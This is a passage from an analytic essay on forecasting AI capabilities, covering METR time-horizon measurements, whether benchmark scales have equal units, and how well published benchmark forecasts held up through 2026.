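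Cotra doubts that this holds completely, because people benefit from understanding the whole project, and dividing six months of work cleanly might take two months. A METR colleague has proposed measuring how long a large team, rather than one person, would need. A large team would need little time for a project that divides easily, however many hours of work it contained.

Other tasks in the update are hard because they need judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tasks matter for predicting whether AI could take over AI research, where choosing a good question may be harder than running the experiment.

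The evaluation-design results are hard to interpret. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Both can be true only if the bar is lower than real usefulness. The ratings are better evidence that models improved over the year than that they can now design useful evaluations.

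OpenAI similarly reported that its models do less well on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. But METR's tasks are both easier and simpler to check, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from the need for judgment. To separate the two, a forecaster would have to compare equally difficult tasks that differ only in how easy the answers are to check.

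Even then, a trend would be hard to fit. An automatic test can score thousands of attempts as right or wrong, but an expert has to spend time assessing each evaluation design, and experts may disagree. A rating that moves from clearly below a bar to borderline above it shows improvement, but not how much more is needed. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind METR's update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

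## Whether equal steps in difficulty are equal gains in capability

Ratings such as "clearly below the bar" and "borderline above the bar" rank models but don't measure how far apart they are. A time horizon seems to measure both rank and distance, since each doubling moves a model equally far up METR's plot. Whether equal steps on the plot are equal gains in capability depends on how analysts build the scale.

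### An order and a scale with equal units

Ordering tasks by difficulty shows which of two tasks is harder, but not by how much. Measuring that requires a scale with equal units, called an interval scale. Gregory Lewis (2026) illustrates the difference with temperature and exam scores in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but a person who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is not 50% better at mathematics than someone who scores 4.

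Any transformation that always increases, such as squaring positive numbers, keeps the order and changes the distances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer releases one model a year:

| Year | Ability | Ability squared | Square root of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 2.24 |

Progress is steady in the second column, speeds up in the third and slows down in the fourth, although the models are the same. All three sets of labels fit past results equally well, provided the analyst rewrites the formula for success rates to match. But they lead to different forecasts. A straight line through the abilities reaches 10 in year 10. Extending the squares by their latest yearly gain of 9 gives 70 in year 10, which corresponds to an ability of only 8.4.

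Time horizons have the same problem. Lewis gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 one of 719 minutes. Measured in minutes, that increase is larger than all earlier AI progress combined, but it is only 1.3 doublings, compared with about 6.4 from the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5.

Lewis finds the first description absurd and offers a reason to prefer the logarithm. Research on human response times suggests that the time people need grows roughly exponentially as a task gets harder for them. If so, exponential growth in horizons could reflect steady growth in ability, with the exponential coming from how people's working times vary. The argument for plotting horizons on a logarithmic scale is plausible, but it does not establish that every doubling is an equal gain.

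### What the Rasch model fixes

In the Rasch model, one more unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. Lewis compares this to chess ratings, where a given lead in points always means the same odds of winning. Treating the units as equal still depends on three assumptions.

The first is the shape of the curve. On the logistic curve, the step from 99% to 99.9% success is 2.3 times as large as the step from 50% to 73%. On a curve based on the normal distribution, it is only 1.2 times as large. The two curves nearly agree in the middle of the range, so the choice matters most for very high and very low success rates, where benchmarks provide the least evidence. Lewis notes that when Epoch AI replaced the logistic curve in its index with a straight line cut off at both ends, the fit was almost identical (R² of 0.864 and 0.868). The choice can be tested with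 enough data. For example, chess organisations switched from the normal curve to the logistic one because weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted.

The second assumption is that all tasks have the same discrimination. The Epoch Capabilities Index lets discrimination vary, so a gain of one index point multiplies the odds of success by a different factor on each benchmark. Mokken scaling also drops the requirement that the curves share a shape, and the data then determine only the order of the models.

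The third is that the forecaster cares about success on the benchmark itself. Even a perfect Rasch scale measures only the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, and equal gains in those odds need not be equal gains in mathematical ability or economic usefulness.

These assumptions matter for claims that progress has accelerated. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones in Epoch AI's index. Many of the newer benchmarks test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of the reasoning models that appeared around the same time. Adding them could have given more weight to what the new models did best and made steady progress look like acceleration.

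Lewis suspects a similar effect in METR's suite. The logarithm of the horizon rises almost linearly with the share of tasks solved, at about one doubling for every 6 percentage points. Growth sped up at a score of around 25%, about where the suite moves from the very short SWAA tasks to the longer HCAST tasks. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, the measured horizon would grow faster from that point even if progress were steady. Lewis calls the evidence from Epoch AI's index far from conclusive, because the same pattern would appear if ability really had accelerated. But because the same effect could be present in both measures, the index and the time horizon are not fully independent evidence of an acceleration.

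### Converting human time into difficulty

METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026, using the 228 tasks of the January suite and the results of 26 models. They started from the version of METR's curve in which all models share one slope:

log(p/(1 - p)) = α - β·log2 t

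Here p is the chance of success, α is the model's ability, t is the task's human time and β is the shared slope. They then replaced log2 t with a flexible function f:

log(p/(1 - p)) = α - β·f(log2 t)

The function f is a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces. It can be steep in some places and flat in others, but it never falls. All 26 models share it, so it converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR (2026) also tried splines, but fitted a separate one to each model and found no improvement over the shared-slope curve.

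A second version of the analysis uses item response theory. It gives each task its own difficulty, scattered around the value of f for the task's length, and tasks from the same family share part of the scatter. A model's horizon is the length at which it would succeed half the time on average, accounting for this scatter.

The resulting curve is close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Tasks in that range differ in difficulty, but their length hardly predicts which are harder. Nguyen and Fithian do not give a cause. METR's contractors may have spent much of their time on short tasks reading instructions and working out how to submit an answer, which would make recorded times a poor guide to difficulty.

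The flat region makes some tenfold gains in horizon much easier than others. In an invented example with β = 1, difficulty rises by 0.2 from 3 to 30 minutes and by 2 from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

| Model's 50% horizon | Success on 3-minute tasks | Success on 30-minute tasks | Success on 5-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 50% | 45% | 10% |
| 30 minutes | 55% | 50% | 12% |
| 5 hours | 90% | 88% | 50% |

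The first tenfold increase changes each success rate by at most 5 percentage points, while the second raises each by at least 35. A trend fitted to these horizons would rise quickly through the flat region and then slow down, even if ability grew at a constant pace.

To test whether the extra flexibility improved predictions, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups. They fitted each method to four groups and predicted the results on the fifth, holding out each group in turn. They used four scoring rules, including two that directly evaluate the 50% and 80% horizons, and three ways of weighting the tasks. Both of their methods had better average scores than the shared-slope curve for all 12 combinations of scoring rule and weighting.

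Much of the gain came from six models, mostly from the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of their new horizons fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the correction changes earlier estimates more than the latest ones. The test held out tasks rather than models, so it does not show that the new curve would forecast future models better.

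### Why the rescaled abilities match METR's plot

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities from their second analysis without converting them into human time. After being stretched and shifted to fit METR's logarithmic scale, the abilities almost exactly matched METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996), and did so more closely than they matched Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons.

In METR's straight-line version, the logarithm of the horizon is α/β, a rescaled ability. In the new version, the analyst must also apply the inverse of f to α/β to get the matching human time. The flat region strongly affects this conversion for models whose horizons fall within it, but it has little effect on the abilities, which depend on results across the whole suite.

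METR's plot can therefore be read as a plot of Rasch ability, where equal steps are roughly equal increases in the log-odds of success, even where the labels in minutes are wrong. This supports METR's trend as a measure of progress on the suite. The match was not guaranteed, though, and the conversion from time to difficulty could turn flat or steep again for tasks longer than those in the suite. A method that assumes a straight line would not detect that change.

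### Five questions about validity

Nguyen and Fithian propose five questions for any scale that expresses AI ability in outside units such as human time:

1. Do the tasks represent the real work that the scale is supposed to be about?
2. Do one ability per model and one difficulty per task describe the results well, or would more numbers do much better?
3. Does the outside measure have the same objective meaning for every task, is that meaning relevant, and is the measurement accurate?
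4. Does the outside measure predict which tasks models find difficult?
5. Does a given step on the outside measure correspond to the same change in difficulty everywhere on the scale?

They assume the first three answers are yes and test only the last two. On METR's suite, the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty well overall but poorly for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, which also makes the answer to the fifth question no.

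Critics have concentrated on the first three. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, for example, begins with the tasks' lack of realism. METR accepts much of this criticism, and reports that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. METR also says that any task that can be graded automatically can be used to train models, so it is hard to build a benchmark that does not overstate real-world performance.

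As with errors in human times, this gap would leave the doubling time unchanged if it were constant, but a gap that grew with task length would mean that progress on real work is slower than the trend suggests. METR has said it does not know which is the case.

### Whether one number per task is enough

Repeated runs provide evidence on the second question. GPT-5 passed every run or failed every run on about two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the models, with every run having the same result in 83% of model-task pairs. METR's shared-slope curve predicts about 60% if runs are independent.

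The difference is large because independent runs rarely agree when a model has a 50% chance of solving each task. Six runs on the same task will all succeed or all fail only 3% of the time. If the model instead always solves half of the tasks and always fails the other half, its average is still 50%, but its runs always agree.

This rules out the idea that human time alone determines a model's chance of success, but one difficulty number per task may still be enough. Two tasks that both take people two hours may differ greatly in difficulty for every model, and a single number per task can describe that unless the order of difficulty differs between models. If one model always solves task X and always fails task Y, while another does the reverse, no ranking of the two tasks fits both models. Nguyen and Fithian allow for such cases by letting repeated runs be correlated even after accounting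 for ability and difficulty, but they do not test whether a second dimension would predict better.

On other benchmarks, a single number captures a lot, though part of what it captures may be model size. As Kearns argues, the statistical methods that psychologists use to find a general ability were designed for people, who have nothing like a parameter count. Among frontier models of similar size, differences in training could matter more and a common ability could matter less.

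A measure of general ability also depends on which tests it includes. Lewis points out that human IQ tests avoid specialised knowledge, which helps one number summarise the results, and that the common factor would be weaker if AI models took IQ tests or people took AI benchmarks. Adding many hard programming benchmarks to an index raises the scores of models that are good at programming. ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath fall in opposite orders of difficulty for people and AI models, which is consistent with this. A single number is therefore most useful for comparing similar models on similar tasks, and least useful for a new kind of task or training method.

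### Where human time predicts little

METR examined the fourth question outside its own task suite in a cross-domain study. Human time predicted difficulty well on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it seemed to predict GPT-4 Turbo's results but was little help in predicting those of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In video understanding, video length had little effect on success rates. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under 2 minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that slow decline would put the 50% horizon above 1,000 minutes, although no video in the test was nearly that long. METR then counted only the length of the segments needed to answer each question. On 3,000 questions, each doubling of that length changed GPT-4o mini's success rate by about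 -0.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval -2.1 to +0.3).

These tests measured difficulty by video length instead of timing people on the tasks. A person can skip to the relevant part of an hour-long video, so the task may take only a few minutes. METR also suggests that longer videos do not require more steps of reasoning. The result is a good reason not to use a convenient proxy in place of human time, but it is weak evidence against human time as a measure of difficulty. The same applies to SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, where the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

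Even where human time is known, tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty for AI systems across domains. In METR's study, time horizons for using a computer through its visual interface were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. Epoch AI gives the example of OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks that took people a median of about 112 seconds. People succeeded on about 73% of them, while the best AI systems at the time succeeded on a little over 40%. Yet those systems could search long texts that would take most people days to read.

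The broadest evidence comes from office and professional work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested 41 models on more than 12,000 specific examples they wrote from 6,648 tasks in the US Department of Labor's list of what workers do. People with relevant job experience rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

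The success rate fell only slightly with task length. A tenfold increase in the time a task takes a human lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, compared with 1.08 when the researchers analysed METR's data. A 60% success rate would therefore fall to 53% on these tasks and to 34% on METR's. The same increase in time lowered the log-odds by 0.34 in architecture and engineering and by 0.29 in computing and mathematics, but its effect was indistinguishable from zero in about half of the job families, including law and production.

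Mertens and colleagues checked several explanations for the difference in slope. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks only changed its slope from -1.08 to -0.99. Errors in the reported times would flatten a curve, but the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. They think the difference more likely comes from the kind of work, since METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers.

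Task format may also contribute to the gap. Models received all the information they needed in the prompt and wrote answers of up to 700 words, while METR's tasks often require many actions in a working environment. An early error in a long program can ruin everything after it, but a long report can be acceptable despite a few weak paragraphs. The slope for computing and mathematics was nearly as flat as the average, so subject matter alone probably does not explain the gap.

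### Why a flat curve makes doubling times misleading

On Mertens and colleagues' tasks, the length of tasks that frontier models completed at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. That is faster than most of METR's estimates, but the success rate on tasks about 1.5 hours long rose only from 60% to 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025.

The two findings are consistent because the curve is so flat. Doubling a task's length lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.08, so raising the log-odds by 0.08 doubles the horizon. At a 60% success rate, this is a gain of 2 percentage points. On a curve with a slope of -1.08, doubling the horizon takes a gain of between 7 and 8 points.

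The horizon also depends heavily on the chosen success rate. With a slope of -0.27, the 50% horizon is more than 100,000 times as long as the 80% horizon, compared with four to six times as long on METR's tasks. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rate. Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks, so tasks did not suddenly become possible at any particular length.

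### Comparing models with people who also fail

METR's horizons require a model to succeed at a fixed rate, usually 50%, however long the task. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, objects that people do not meet this standard either. In METR's data, human testers had a 50% horizon of 98 minutes, while GPT-5's was 137 minutes. The post argues that if human-level performance means doing as well as people do, models should be compared with the human success rate at each task length.

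People's success falls more slowly as tasks get longer, so the two curves cross. The post puts the crossing at about 4.5 hours for GPT-5. Its figures imply roughly these success rates:

| Task length | Human testers | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 66% | 78% |
| 98 minutes | 50% | 57% |
| 4.5 hours | 36% | 36% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 17% |

The post proposes using this crossing point as the model's horizon. If the model's log-odds are a - b·log t and the human testers' are A - B·log t, the curves cross where

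log t = (a - A)/(b - B)

Measured this way, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. The crossing point moves towards infinity as the model's slope approaches the human one. This can happen even if both the model and humans succeed less often on longer tasks, as long as the model does better than humans on shorter tasks.

Claude Opus 4.5 shows how unstable the measure is. Its slope of 0.40 was so close to the human testers' 0.38 that its calculated horizon was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, compared with 440 minutes for the previous leader, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If stronger testers had succeeded on 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would have been 36 minutes, slightly shorter than its predecessor's. The post warns against taking the larger number literally.

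METR's main reply is that many of the testers' failures had little to do with ability, so their success rates probably understate what motivated professionals can do. A commenter also objected that the slopes of successive models rose and fell without a consistent trend. The post's author replied that the trend among OpenAI's models was statistically significant (p ≈ 0.04), but acknowledged that the trend across all companies was significant only with Claude Opus 4.5 included.

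The crossing point also shares a weakness of METR's own fit, in which failures on easy tasks flatten a model's curve and can lengthen its horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse on the shortest tasks than the models before it.

The objection is still right that a 50% success rate is not the same as human level, and nobody knows how often skilled people would succeed on METR's longest tasks. ErnestScribbler corrected task lengths for failed human attempts, which addresses part of this problem without comparing two uncertain slopes. METR made a simpler correction in its cross-domain study, dividing human times on OSWorld by the human success rate of 72%.

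### When a rough scale is good enough

Forecasting is possible even if equal steps in difficulty are not equal gains in capability. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when a model will solve half of a fixed set of eight-hour software tasks. The trend has to continue and the tasks have to be placed correctly on the difficulty scale, but the gain in capability from four-hour to eight-hour tasks does not have to equal the gain from one-hour to two-hour tasks.

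METR defends its long-run doubling time by pointing out that the trend is much the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, and they find that METR's horizons match Rasch abilities, which supports using the trend within the suite. Even Lewis, who thinks no measure of AI capability has truly equal units, accepts that benchmarks can show which models are better and sometimes which gaps are clearly larger. He notes that early thermometers also disagreed with one another, and that scientists improved them gradually as theory and measurement developed together.

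A forecaster needs a scale with equal units to claim that progress has accelerated, that one release was a bigger advance than another, or that the next tenfold increase in task length will be as easy as the last. The last claim is the riskiest for predicting capability thresholds because it concerns tasks beyond the range where anyone has checked how time converts to difficulty.

Forecasting success rates at fixed task lengths is one way to avoid relying on the conversion. Nguyen and Fithian plot each model's estimated chance of success against its release date, for tasks of 15 seconds, 1 minute, 4 minutes and so on up to 16 hours. The wider the gap between the lines for two lengths, the larger the gain in ability that the longer horizon represents. The lines for 4 and 15 minutes are close together, so moving from a 4-minute horizon to a 15-minute one represents little extra ability.

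## How well the forecasts have come true

A good fit to past results is only a weak test of a curve. A stronger test is to compare its predictions with results the forecaster had not seen. For this test to be fair, the forecaster has to fix the prediction in advance, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. The forecaster should also compare the prediction with a simple baseline, such as assuming that the best score will not change or that the recent trend will continue. Without a baseline, a small error may only mean that the result was easy to predict. The stated range of uncertainty should be narrow enough that the outcome could fall outside it. The target should also lie beyond the fitted data, in compute or in time, because filling a gap between known results is much easier than predicting beyond them.

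### Back-tests on models up to 2023

In 2023 David Owen of Epoch AI back-tested forecasts on BIG-Bench and MMLU, using 36 model sizes from 11 architectures. Owen used scaling laws to estimate each model's loss from its size and amount of training text, then fitted an S-shaped curve from loss to score using only the weaker models. Owen then compared the curve's predictions with the stronger models' scores.

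Forecasts of overall scores were off by 6 percentage points on average when the curve was extended over a tenfold increase in compute, and the error grew as the curve was extended further. On single tasks, more than half of the forecasts had an error below 10%, but some missed by far more, especially on multiple-choice tasks. The curves still did better than a simple forecast based on each task's average score. The curves worked only where the weaker models had already made some progress.

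Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) found in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* that the result of a back-test depends heavily on what the researcher holds out. They collected 56,143 BIG-Bench results from 51 models in six families and trained a small neural network to predict a score from the model's family and size, the task, and the number of solved examples in the prompt.

| Results held out | Variation explained (R²) | Typical error |
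|---|---|---|
| A random tenth of all results | 95% | 5 points |
| Some families' results on some tasks | 86% | 8 points |
| All results of the largest GPT-3 model | 70% | 13 points |
| All results of the largest PaLM model | 15% | 27 points |

Only the last two rows resemble a forecast. When a random tenth of the results is held out, the training data often includes results for the same model on the same task with a different number of examples. The network predicted emergent tasks almost as well as others in that test (R² of 94% and 95%) because other results in the training data already showed the jump.

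PaLM's results were especially hard to predict because the model came in only three sizes, and the largest had more than eight times as many parameters as the next. When Ye and colleagues used a tenth of the largest model's results only to choose the network's settings, R² on the rest rose from 15% to 57%. A small leak from the test data can therefore make a method look much better at forecasting than it is.

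### How often a downstream scaling law holds

A back-test assumes that there is a regular curve to extend. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked this assumption on 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, who had proposed a law of this form:

score = a·e^(cx) + b

Here x measures a model's error at predicting a chosen validation text, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) followed the law closely. On the other 28, scores changed direction, jumped, had no trend, varied too much to show a clear curve, or got worse as models improved.

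The choice of validation text can reverse a conclusion about which models do better at equal loss. Gadre and colleagues trained models on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, and tested them on CoQA, a set of questions about conversations. The models trained on RedPajama did better when compared at equal loss on C4, but those trained on C4 did better when compared at equal loss on a collection of program code.

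Small differences in experimental setup can also change how scores scale. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies, and three showed different patterns. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in the first study, which offered fewer answer options, but followed a clean scaling law in the second. BoolQ showed a trend in the first study but not in the second, where the models' losses covered too narrow a range to reveal one.

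The 39% measures how often one type of curve fitted known results, not the success rate of forecasts. A steep S-shaped rise counted as a failure, even though other researchers routinely fit such rises. The BoolQ result also suggests that some failures would disappear with a wider range of models. But a forecaster who hasn't checked a task's curve has no good reason to expect it to be regular.

### The upper boundary of scores at a given compute

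Models pretrained with the same compute can score very differently, depending on what their developers do afterwards. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, therefore predicted the score a very good model can reach, not the average score. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models do not exceed. They avoided the single best score, which may be a fluke. For example, one small model built on Llama 3.2 scored 83% on BBH, while the next best model with the same base scored 36%.

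The boundary is an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute. The fitting procedure penalises a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it, which places the curve near the top of the data.

Zhang and colleagues divided models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted the boundary on one period and tested it on the next. If the boundary has not moved, about 98% of the new models should fall on or below it. The actual share stayed within 2 percentage points of 98% on four of the six benchmarks: BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR (reasoning over long stories).

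This standard allows up to 4% of new models to exceed the boundary, twice the intended 2%. Across all six benchmarks, the forecasts had an average error of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute, so using compute reduced the error by only 1.4 points.

The main exception was MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a competition mathematics benchmark, where the boundary kept rising. It also moved somewhat on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The researchers then tested about 2,400 more models, released up to March 2026, and the old boundaries mostly held. Mathematics was again the main exception, and the rise there came mostly from models with a lot of compute.

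Two of their estimates show how much mathematics scores rose. Training a model with 13 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 FLOP. At that compute, the fitted boundary is 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on MATH Level 5. A separate fit by model size, which includes the newer models, puts the latest boundary for models of that size at 52% on MMLU-Pro and 94% on MATH Level 5. A developer who relied on the compute boundary would have been about right on MMLU-Pro but 40 points too low on MATH Level 5.

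The researchers used only levels of compute that appeared in both periods, so these tests show whether a boundary shifts over time but not whether it extends to larger models.

### The 2025 forecast for SWE-bench Verified

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues published a forecast in February 2025 that comes closer to a fair test. They predicted results on SWE-bench Verified in two steps. First, they used the best model's release date and a straight line to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Then they used an S-shaped curve to convert the rating to a benchmark score.

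They chose this route after back-testing six methods on 38 models and six question-answering benchmarks. The route's typical error for the best models was 9.5 points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from release dates and 11.9 directly from compute. Another route had an error of 8.2 points, but it required benchmark scores that many leading models lacked. Some test windows covered only two months, so the back-test gave little evidence about a forecast a year ahead.

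The team made separate forecasts for simple agents, which give a model a few basic tools, and for the best publicly known agents, whose designers may tailor them to the benchmark.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, January 2026 | 54% | 76.8% |
| Best agent, January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% |
| Best agent reaches 90% | March 2026 | By 7 April 2026 (93.9%) |
| Simple agent reaches 90% | January 2028 | By 1 September 2026 (97.0%) |

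The first outcome comes from a run that Willison (2026) describes in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*. According to SWE-bench, the benchmark's maintainers test every model with the same minimal agent, a plain loop with access to a command line, so that the results compare models rather than agents. Claude Opus 4.5 came first, and the top ten models all scored at least 70%. The run took place a month after the target date, but Claude Opus 4.5 had been available since November.

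Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score of any agent in November 2025, 80.9%, according to ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner*. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% the following February.

The forecast was therefore 23 points too low for simple agents and 6 points too high for the best ones. Both predictions were still more accurate than assuming no change from early 2025. At that time, a simple agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks, and the best public agent using that model solved 62%. Assuming no change would have given errors of 44 and 19 points.

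Pimpale and colleagues' larger mistake was to expect a gap of 33 points between the two kinds of agent, when it was only 4. Better models apparently needed an elaborate agent much less.

The predicted date for the best agents to reach 90% was very accurate. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026), dated 7 April, reports a score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. Some of this accuracy was luck, because the best score was behind the forecast in January and then rose 13 points with a single model. The 95% interval ran from October 2025 to September 2027, so a much later date would also have counted as a success. For simple agents, the predicted date was at least 16 months too late, because Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

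The team also expected agents to match the expert baseline on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Because the interval spans almost eight years, the outcome is likely to fall inside it, but the forecast is little help to a developer deciding when to prepare.

### Two forecasts of time horizons in 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that any model would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. At the time, Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours.

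Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year would end with a horizon of over 100 hours. Cotra cited the new estimate and agents that had completed very precisely specified projects, such as writing a web browser, that would take a person weeks or months.

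Most of the difference between the two forecasts comes from the doubling time. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.5's 4.9-hour time horizon in late November 2025 and applies three doubling times from METR's January revision.

| Doubling time | Period it describes | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | Since 2019 | 20 hours |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | 41 hours |
| 89 days | Since 2024 | 112 hours |

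Cotra's first median was close to the long-run trend, and the revised guess was close to the fastest trend. According to press coverage in late 2026, models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week (roughly 40 hours). That would put the outcome near the top of the range Cotra gave in January and well below the revised guess. The comparison is loose because "about a week" is not a 50% horizon on the original suite, which cannot measure horizons that long.

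The revision may have given too much weight to a single noisy estimate. A doubling time of 131 days predicts a horizon of about 7 hours for a model released at the same time as Claude Opus 4.6. METR's wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 includes that value, and several of METR's alternative analyses gave estimates close to it. The first forecast was probably too low, but Claude Opus 4.6 alone was not strong evidence of a much faster trend.

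The forecast for Claude Mythos Preview covered a much shorter period. In April 2026, before METR had published a result for the model, Donahue estimated its horizon at about 16 hours. Donahue used item response theory to combine developers' benchmark results into one capability score per model, then fitted a line from that score to the logarithm of METR's horizon for 14 recent models. Leaving out one model at a time gave a typical error of 9%. But Mythos Preview's score was almost ten points higher than any of those models' scores, so the estimate required extending the line beyond the data used to fit it.

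METR's suite later gave only a lower bound of 16 hours for the model's horizon. The estimate is consistent with this bound, but so is any horizon above 16 hours. The result is clearer evidence against estimates below 16 hours, such as the median of 10.5 hours that Donahue obtained by using six benchmarks separately.

A simple extrapolation would have done just as well. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in early February and doubling every 131 days gives 16.5 hours by 7 April, without using any of Mythos Preview's benchmark scores. The agreement supports the estimate but does not show that the more elaborate method added anything.

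### What caused the errors

New training methods can raise scores without more pretraining compute, which makes forecasts based on that compute too low. The clearest case is mathematics, where the boundary rose at the same pretraining compute after developers began training models to reason.

A model can also score higher by using more computation when it answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B solved nearly twice as many problems in its high-effort mode as in its standard one, according to SWE-rebench, a site that tests models on programming tasks. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their method did not account for such gains and might predict too little progress. Most of the top ten models in the February 2026 run used high reasoning settings, which probably explains part of the 23-point error in the forecast for simple agents.

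Scores also change with the test setup. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compared the same OpenAI models in a plain command-line agent and in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. Codex scored higher by about 4 points with GPT-5.4 and by 25 with the older GPT-5. The gap between simple and elaborate agents has also shrunk on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly when the institute upgraded its agent, test environments and token limits in February 2026. A trend that combined the old and new scores would therefore overstate how much the models improved.

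A forecast can come true for the wrong reason if the benchmark's tasks were in a model's training data. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated in this way. Epoch AI had estimated that 5 to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were faulty. If those tasks cannot be solved from the information given, a model that had not trained on them could score at most about 95%, so a score of 97% is reason to suspect contamination. So although the forecast of when the best agents would reach 90% was accurate, it is weaker evidence of a correctly predicted gain in programming ability than it first appears.

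Contamination is unlikely to explain all of the progress. OpenAI reports that the best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro, the longer and more realistic benchmark it then recommended, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, though those tasks are public too. In mathematics, Zhang and colleagues tested whether models released after the 2025 AIME, a high-school competition, scored higher on it than their results on older problems would predict. Among 90 models, the difference was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15), so a modest effect remains possible.

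The forecaster may also choose the wrong curve. Donahue fitted six types of curve to data from the same 19 models, and their estimates for Mythos Preview ranged from 7.7 to 27.1 hours. The curve with the highest R² (0.978) gave the lowest estimate, so how well a curve fit the data did not show whether it was the right one to extend.

These causes are hard to separate after the fact because several usually change at once. To find how much each contributed to the 23-point miss on SWE-bench Verified, researchers would have to run the 2026 models under the 2025 conditions (the same tools, a limit of 50 messages and no extended reasoning) and then change one condition at a time. They could then test the models on new tasks of the same difficulty to see how much of the remaining gain came from contamination.

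### Which kinds of prediction have done best

Forecasts have been most accurate when one developer controlled the training and the smaller models had already begun to succeed. Both conditions held for GPT-4's HumanEval forecast and for the model ladders, whose errors averaged about 4 points. When the models came from different developers, forecasts of overall scores have been more accurate than forecasts for single tasks.

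The rate of progress over time has been easier to predict than the level a particular model will reach. But METR's revised doubling times show that changing the tasks can change the rate, and small differences in rate add up over a year. Forecasts of the best available result have also been more accurate than forecasts that assumed a particular method. When a simple agent stopped working well, developers could try a better agent, more computation or a new training method, and whichever worked raised the best score.

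The largest errors in the dated forecasts were underestimates of progress. Pimpale and colleagues had identified this risk, but all their intervals for when agents would reach a given score extended further towards late dates than early ones. Simple agents reached the forecast score on SWE-bench Verified more than a year before the predicted date.

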